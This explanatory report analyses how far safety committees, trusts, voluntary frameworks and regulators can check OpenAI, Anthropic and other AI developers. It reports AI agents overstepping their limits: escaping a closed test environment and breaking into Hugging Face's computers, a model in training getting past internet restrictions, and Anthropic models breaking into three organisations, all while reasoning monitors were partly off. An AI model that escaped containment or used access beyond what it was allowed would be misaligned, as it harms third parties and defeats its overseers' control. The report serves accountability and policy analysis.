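California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Google's promise to DeepMind may have had no outside enforcer. But the California agreement sets no fines, and it does not give the attorney general the right to inspect OpenAI's laboratories or read the committee's minutes.

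OpenAI also does not have to tell either attorney general when its Safety and Security Committee objects or when management resists. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not require the Safety and Security Committee to meet the office. OpenAI must pay for experts to advise Bonta, but only on large changes such as a sale of control. By contrast, a British nuclear operator must tell its regulator whenever it rejects its committee's advice.

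The agreements let a public official take OpenAI to court, which raises S, the size of the punishment for an override in the inequality, by an uncertain amount. They raise q, the chance that an outsider finds out, much less. One critic, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. But so little of the committee's work is public that outsiders would have had difficulty seeing this even if it had happened.

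### Two delays disclosed in court

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he had to testify in Musk's case, and Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had caused a delay by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

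Kolter's testimony about the delays is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety function works, because he was under oath and no regulator had ordered either delay. But he did not identify the models, how long they waited or what OpenAI lost by waiting. A two-month wait while competing with Google and Anthropic would be much stronger evidence than a routine two-day wait to finish some tests. The lack of resistance could mean that management respected the committee, or that the committee had not asked for anything management minded giving.

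The public learnt of the delays only through Musk's lawsuit. Without it, the committee's record would probably still be secret, and the attorneys general had not required OpenAI to publish it. The agreement with California does require a public report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when and how the committee had acted.

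### The attack on Hugging Face

A much harder test came that July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on unreleased models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

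According to the coalition's account, which draws largely on OpenAI's publications, OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the following weekend. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

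None of these decisions concerned a release. The committee's clearest power is to halt releases, although its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). This statement indicates that the committee had a role after the attack, but not whether it had one before.

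Stopping one internal test for a few days in June would probably have cost OpenAI far less than delaying a product, so a high D probably does not explain the failure well. The responders seem to have underestimated p, the chance of serious harm, as managers did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. A regulator's threat of punishment might not have changed their minds, but an inspector with access to the incident log might have, though only if the inspector understood the log better than the responders did.

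### The standards the committee works with

A committee that wants to block a model can support its case with a written standard. OpenAI's main standard is the Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's capabilities become dangerous and what safeguards it then needs. The coalition found that OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework still did not include the committee's power to halt the release of a model below the risk thresholds.

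The framework left the safeguards for the most dangerous category, called critical, to a later update, which OpenAI promised to write before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its new model, Astra, as critical for cyberattacks without having completed the update. It listed the protections it was using for Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring. But it had chosen them as the need arose, so the committee had no earlier standard to judge them by.

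In May OpenAI had also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. In California a developer can face civil penalties for breaking such a framework. The coalition complains that the Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. It does not commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that becomes critical, and it applies mainly to models that the company releases. As a result, OpenAI can be fined more easily over its weaker promises than over its stronger ones, though a company might sensibly avoid making every internal goal legally binding, since it may then set lower goals.

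OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The US Navy's submarine programme likewise puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said that it was still working on the framework. If it adopts them, the committee will have a specific argument to examine and, if necessary, reject.

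### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped work several times in the months after the attack. In August it paused a significant share of its training and testing of Astra and similar models until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Late that month it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported.

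These choices put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and no licensing regulator oversees it, so they count against the claim that a company in that position will always put speed first. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports on a proposal published around the start of December, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They wanted common standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind.

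But OpenAI describes the pauses as company decisions, and no public evidence appears to show that the committee ordered any of them or the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have insisted on all of them or only heard about them afterwards. If management made these decisions, the pauses show that managers were worried that summer and autumn, but not what would have happened if only the committee had been worried. The only delays that a public source attributes to the committee are those from Kolter's two formal requests.

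The timing also makes the pauses hard to interpret. By September, OpenAI faced bad publicity, a formal California investigation and unrest among its staff, 394 of whom had signed a petition to slow frontier development. Management therefore had selfish as well as public-spirited reasons to pause. Because several authorities were watching the company, the pauses are not a clean example of self-regulation.

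### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and on keeping its models in line with human intentions. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases and coined "pacing", the petition's term for slowing AI development.

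In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies because these were responsible for overseeing safety. They denied leaking a story about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor, and said they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that Korbak had followed the company's policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni had discussed his contacts with outside organisations with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. By their account, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, they said, she reported it within minutes.

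The letter mainly asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. The three employees also warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once and not only in their dealings with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Korbak said OpenAI had given him the reason only orally and without details. METR declined to comment.

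Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. A company that develops models capable of cyberattacks has good reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee can sincerely believe that a disclosure was allowed when it was not. But the researchers say the rules for working with METR were still changing while they did the work. If that is true, even a fair dismissal would lead other staff to avoid outside evaluators.

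The company replied publicly to the letter. The committee does not seem to have done so, though it may have considered the matter in private. The written agreements do not require the committee to review the dismissal of safety staff. OpenAI's staff had to appeal to a committee of the company's own directors, whereas a nuclear operator accused of punishing engineers for raising concerns could face an investigation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can demand the records and reach its own conclusion.

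OpenAI said it still supported outside evaluators, and in November it announced places for staff from four organisations. But some researchers said their access was narrower than Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Another safety employee, David Robinson, left by choice after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that his essay in The Atlantic described a broken safety culture that fixed problems only after they appeared. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

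### California's lawsuit

At the end of September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. Federal officials and other states were also investigating (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, 2026).

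No court has yet tested the allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public by saying that it tested them under strict control. He blames an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models.

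These allegations differ from OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI mainly needed better monitoring and people who could interpret the results if staff missed the significance of what they saw in May and June. But if staff understood the danger and managers carried on anyway, the company needed a safety function that could stop those managers. The decision of 27 June fits either account, because the responders noticed the activity and decided they could let it continue.

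According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number alone does not show how serious those incidents were. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and other material that was already public, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had promised to give his office timely information about its operations in preparation for their regular meetings. If his account is right, that promise did little to help him get detailed records when he needed them.

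Bonta based the lawsuit on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement. His opening summary of the case mentions neither the agreement nor the Safety and Security Committee. One likely reason is that he is seeking penalties, which the agreement does not provide for. A breach would also be hard to prove. To show that directors had considered anything besides the mission, Bonta would need evidence of what they discussed, and the agreement does not entitle him to their minutes.

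The defendants are the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. Suing both makes sense if the nonprofit controls the company as the agreements intended. It also puts the committee's members in an awkward position, because if they admitted that they had warned management, the admission could be used against the organisation they serve.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* noted that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. Two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company now monitored all internal uses of its models that involved tools. IT之家 reported that OpenAI also said it could stop a research model's output within 35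 seconds of being ordered to. This may well contain an agent faster than any committee could meet, but it still depends on someone at OpenAI giving the order.

The lawsuit may reveal what the committee knew before July. Kolter kept the committee's decisions confidential until he had to testify, and Bonta's lawyers can now seek its records and question its members under oath.

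## Anthropic and other developers' voluntary commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no agreement like the one OpenAI signed with two attorneys general. It was never a charity, so no state official had a say in its structure. Its safety function depends on a policy the company wrote for itself and on a trust that chooses most of its directors. Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026, paused some of its work that summer, and sold shares to the public in November.

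### The policy and the officer who runs it

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times. It describes its approach to governing risk as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" (Anthropic, 2026). The early versions of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could substantially help somebody build a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included tighter protection against theft and stronger barriers to misuse.

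A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version committed the company to keeping this post, preparing for safety incidents and letting staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. The company also promised to protect people who reported breaches from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the directors. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

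Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. That gives the officer much more standing than Paul Moore had at HBOS, where the chief executive could remove him. But a co-founder also helps run the business. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give most of this away, but the officer would still be judging products that his own and his colleagues' wealth depends on.

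The 2025 policy let the chief executive and the officer propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the trust. The trust could not veto a change, and no outsider had to agree to it. Staff who thought a change was unwise could appeal only to the people making it.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company added the trust to this structure. The trust's special class of stock, Class T, let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, and its rules are meant to prevent them from having a financial interest in the company.

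Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five seats were occupied in October 2026. The chair was Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

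Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Trustees can advise the board and the company's leaders, a role Anthropic mentioned when it announced an earlier appointment.

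If the Responsible Scaling Officer opposed a release and the chief executive went ahead anyway, the trustees would first have to learn of the dispute. They would then have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some of them with people who would. This might take weeks, while a release takes a day, so the trust is better placed to punish a pattern of careless decisions than to stop a single one.

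### The dispute over the trust's power

The trust's control of the board was incomplete even before the share sale. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats, four of which the trust fills. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

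The new structure gives the founders some influence over the board's deciding seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press report, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a seventh, whose vote could break a tie. But nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic is using an exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. If the founders and trustees disagreed, the founders could therefore block the trust's choice of director, though they could not install their own candidate without the trust.

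The founders also have a way to dissolve the trust. From the start, its design allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic justified by calling the trust experimental. NPR reported that, under the current terms, dissolving it requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, the legal scholar who doubts that companies' social promises are credible without outside enforcers, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help.

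Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust, because any one of them could block a vote against it. The law similarly requires two cabinet secretaries to agree before the head of the Navy's reactor programme can be removed early. But the secretaries belong to a government that has other reasons to want safe reactors, while the founders built the company together and all hold stakes in it.

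Other critics doubt that the trustees would start such a fight. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, relays interviews from The Verge in which a former employee said the trust had no meaningful power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, did not expect the trust to be a key part of governance after the share sale. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke presumably knows a lot about resisting political and financial pressure, but he and his colleagues would have to rely on others to judge whether a model's test results were alarming.

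Anthropic's lawyer had apparently suggested that the board could not put the public first when this conflicted with shareholders' interests. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 LessWrong post, disagreed, arguing that the directors of a public benefit corporation could dismiss the chief executive for the public's sake and win in court, provided they had properly considered the shareholders. If so, the board already has enough legal power, and the harder problem is finding directors who would use it. The trust can help because it chooses most of the directors.

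There seems to be no public record of the trust removing a director or opposing a release. It may have settled disagreements privately, or there may have been none. Outsiders have little information, because when loops wrote, neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that appeared to bind the trust was public.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, and its market value passed $1 trillion. The people who bought the shares got very little control, because their votes can never exceed 49.9% of the total, however many shares they own. The founders hold one Class F share that carries the other 50.1%, even if they give away nearly all their ordinary stock. Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no votes.

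The arrangement keeps impatient investors from voting out a board that delays a product. Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, so they cannot easily claim that a pause surprised them. But the arrangement also removes a possible check on the founders, because investors who thought Anthropic too reckless could not vote out the board either. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that shareholders would have no way to hold the company publicly accountable.

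Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance profit against the public purpose. In a listed Delaware company, those suing need to own together only 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. However, "responsible" development is vague, and a court is unlikely to second-guess directors who considered the question and had no personal conflict of interest. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose only every other year, and it need not publish the report. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

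The share price may affect safety decisions more than shareholders' votes do. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion. Even if that total includes the founders' shares, the other employees own well over $10 million each on average. A safety researcher who recommends a long delay may now be able to see the effect on her own savings and her colleagues'. Employees also hold a separate class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, but staff can have influence without a formal vote, as OpenAI's did when they helped bring Altman back in 2023.

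Selling shares to the public can give outsiders more information, because a listed company must tell investors about risks that could seriously affect its business, and they can sue if it misleads them. This may raise q, the chance in the earlier inequality that an outsider learns of an override, if the override later leads to a large loss. But securities law protects investors' money, so it doesn't require Anthropic to report a disagreement that cost them nothing.

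The founders' voting share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders have gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust could therefore become more powerful in the distant future than it is today. But the most important decisions may have to be made today, while the founders know the technology better than any trustee.

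### The pledge to pause before and after February 2026

In 2023, Anthropic described its original policy as implicitly requiring it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures. The company's own measurements could trigger the pause, whatever its competitors were doing. This was close to a stop order written before anyone knew which product it would delay or what the delay would cost.

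The pledge had already become more flexible by 2025. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It would pause training more capable models if it could not secure them properly. But Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised that it would then publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act.

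In May 2025 Anthropic both followed its policy and loosened it. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. Days earlier it had changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The change may have been justified, because protecting a model from the people who build it is extremely hard. But Anthropic itself set the standard, decided that it was too demanding and declared that it had met the revised version.

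Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on disclosure, through plans for future safety work and regular Risk Reports.

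Anthropic gave reasons that its critics could partly accept. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements. Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. If a careful developer stops, it may lose its influence over how the technology develops, and less careful developers may set the pace.

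This is the problem of D, the cost of delay, from the first section. Anthropic had argued for years that its policy could serve as a model for regulation, and other developers adopted similar policies. When no binding common rule followed, Anthropic kept the parts of its policy that put it at little disadvantage to rivals and gave up the part that could have put it at a large one.

The magazine Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Chris Painter of the nonprofit METR read it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were failing to keep up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The change also weakens the position of a safety officer, who could previously point to a line that the company had promised not to cross. Management can now answer that a competitor is close behind,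 so the officer has to argue about the competitor as well as the model.

The new version does strengthen some parts of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Risk Report must assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing development or releasing a model. It must also assess the marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve it. This gives the trust a formal role in some of the most difficult decisions, which it did not have under the 2025 policy.

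The trustees should use that power sceptically, because every developer in an industry can pass a test of marginal risk even when the overall risk is high. Suppose that five developers have similar models, and that criminals who got hold of any one of them would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Once one company has released its model, the others add almost nothing to the danger, and each of the five can say that a rival would have gone first. All five could pass the test while the public still faced the full 2% risk. Publishing the overall figure in a Risk Report would at least inform the public, but it could not prevent a release.

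### Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026

A few months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic stopped some of its own work, although no law required it to. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack, and had paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

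Anthropic's suspension of the evaluations counts against the claim that only a regulator can make a developer stop. If the company had cared only about speed, it could have corrected the faulty test settings and carried on. The suspension also had a drawback for safety, because Anthropic learnt less about what its models could do while it lasted.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the pauses cost. It reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $180 million a day. A three-week pause that delayed a product expected to add 10% to sales would have cost about $380 million in revenue. But only some of the training stopped, and the company kept selling its existing models. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz found that growth disappointing, but he blamed less popular models, rules on retaining customers' data and possibly the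 season, not the pauses.

It is also unclear who decided on the pauses. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have demanded them, or the chief executive may have ordered them after the break-ins embarrassed the company. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and so knows an industry where inspectors check the safety staff's work. Nothing public shows what the committee or the trust did. As with OpenAI's pauses, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety function had to overcome any resistance.

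The circumstances also made restraint relatively easy to justify. The harm had already happened, the victims were organisations with lawyers, and everybody knew which company was responsible. In the inequality, p was no longer a matter of opinion, and f and R were substantial. A company is likely to stop under those conditions even without a regulator. It is harder to infer what Anthropic would do if its safety staff predicted a catastrophe before there was any sign of it, while a competitor prepared to release a similar model.

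In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company will admit embedded evaluators but will not slow its most advanced work on its own, because it thinks slowing down makes sense only if the whole industry joins in. He also says that Anthropic presents AI systems that help build better AI as central to its business, and warns that it could lose to its rivals if it fails to develop them. A safety officer who wanted to stop such work would be opposing the company's main plan.

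### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI describe in some detail who judges risk and who chooses that person or committee, but their competitors disclose less. The table compares the safety frameworks that three of those competitors published in 2025. Where a framework does not state who can override a decision, the table gives the most likely answer.

| Developer | Named safety decision-maker | Stop authority | Who can override it | Must an override be published? |
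|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | Councils review safeguards when a model approaches a danger threshold | Not stated, presumably Google's leaders | No |
| Meta | No single officer, senior managers decide after an internal review | Managers can stop development or withhold a model | The same managers | No |
| xAI | "Risk owners", whom the company does not name | Company may shut a system down temporarily | Not stated, presumably xAI's leaders | No |

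Google DeepMind comes closest to having a separate safety function, since its councils can review product teams' decisions. But council members work for the company, and its framework does not protect them from removal. At Meta, the people who assess the risk are also responsible for the product, so there are hardly any separate reviewers for management to override. xAI assigns responsibility for particular risks, which may help ensure they are managed, but a risk owner whose job is not protected is unlikely to prevail over a chief executive who wants to move quickly.

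This does not prove that the three companies make worse decisions. A manager at Meta might be more cautious than a safety officer elsewhere, and a written procedure can hide a careless culture. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether they do, because a disagreement at any of the three could stay inside the company.

### How well developers have kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. These included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against the commitments, based on the public record.

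OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. Others deliberately released their weights to the public or had no frontier model to protect. The scores measure whether a company has shown that it kept its promises, so a low score does not establish that it broke them.

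Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic was among them, and version 3.0 of its policy is hard to reconcile with that pledge. Elon Musk's xAI had produced only a draft by the February 2025 deadline. The company said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August. Nobody could fine either company for this, and the main consequence was criticism from campaigners and journalists.

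Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The standard is demanding, and a young industry might reasonably need time to meet it. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or state which capabilities would make it pause development, which leaves a safety officer without a written limit to cite.

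The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The institute wants stricter regulation, and its grades depend heavily on the judges' opinions. The grades also predate the break-ins of 2026 and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, so even the top companies had earned their grades with promises that had not yet required much of them.

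## What public authorities can do to AI developers today

A developer's voluntary promises would matter less if a public authority could punish it for ignoring its safety staff. As of December 2026, the European Union, Britain and the United States do not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, and none of them stations inspectors at a developer as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. But the European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of these models on 2 August 2026, California has had a law on frontier AI since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

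| Jurisdiction | License | Inspect | Compel documents | Maximum fine | Protect safety staff | Prescribe internal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | No, but can order a model off the market | Can test models, no routine visits | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for reporting breaches | Only through a voluntary code |
| California (SB 53) | No | No | By subpoena in an investigation | $1 million per violation | Yes, for certain disclosures | Company must publish its own arrangements |
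| New York (RAISE Act) | No | No routine inspection | By subpoena in an investigation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Through general labour law | Company must publish its own arrangements |
| US federal government | No | No | Yes, in a consumer protection case | Usually none for a first deceptive practice | Mainly at listed companies, for reporting fraud | No |
| Britain | No | Only by agreement | Not under an AI law | None under an AI law | Through general whistleblower law | No |
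| China | In effect, for services offered to the public | Yes | Yes | Set by other laws | No specific protection | General security duties |

### The European Union's new powers

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Their duties began in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

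The Commission's AI Office supervises all this. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* put the company's largest possible fine at a little under €400 million. It also reported that nobody in Brussels was discussing a ban on any model.

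The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in Europe, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. He thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, so a safety officer can report a warning there if the company does not act on it.

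On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins by AI agents. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. The Commission had learnt of some incidents from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported. Virkkunen thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

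When officials in Brussels demand documents from a company, they get only what it has written down, including its staff's mistakes, so they need the skill to notice those mistakes. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, told ZDFheute that the responsible unit needs many more people and much more technical expertise. The EU's cybersecurity agency tests important models itself, but it waited months for access because the United States had briefly blocked exports. An EU official admitted that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement.

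### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released, but the AI Act mainly concerns models that a company has placed on the European market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the Commission's inquiry as a test of whether the law covers escapes by unreleased models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree on whether it does.

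A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise under which the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may cover some models that companies never release publicly.

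Under the official's interpretation, the law would have done little to help a safety officer who wanted to stop OpenAI's tests in June, because it would have applied only once the agents had escaped. A broader interpretation would help such an officer more, but a company could challenge it in court, and officials would have to supervise research as well as products.

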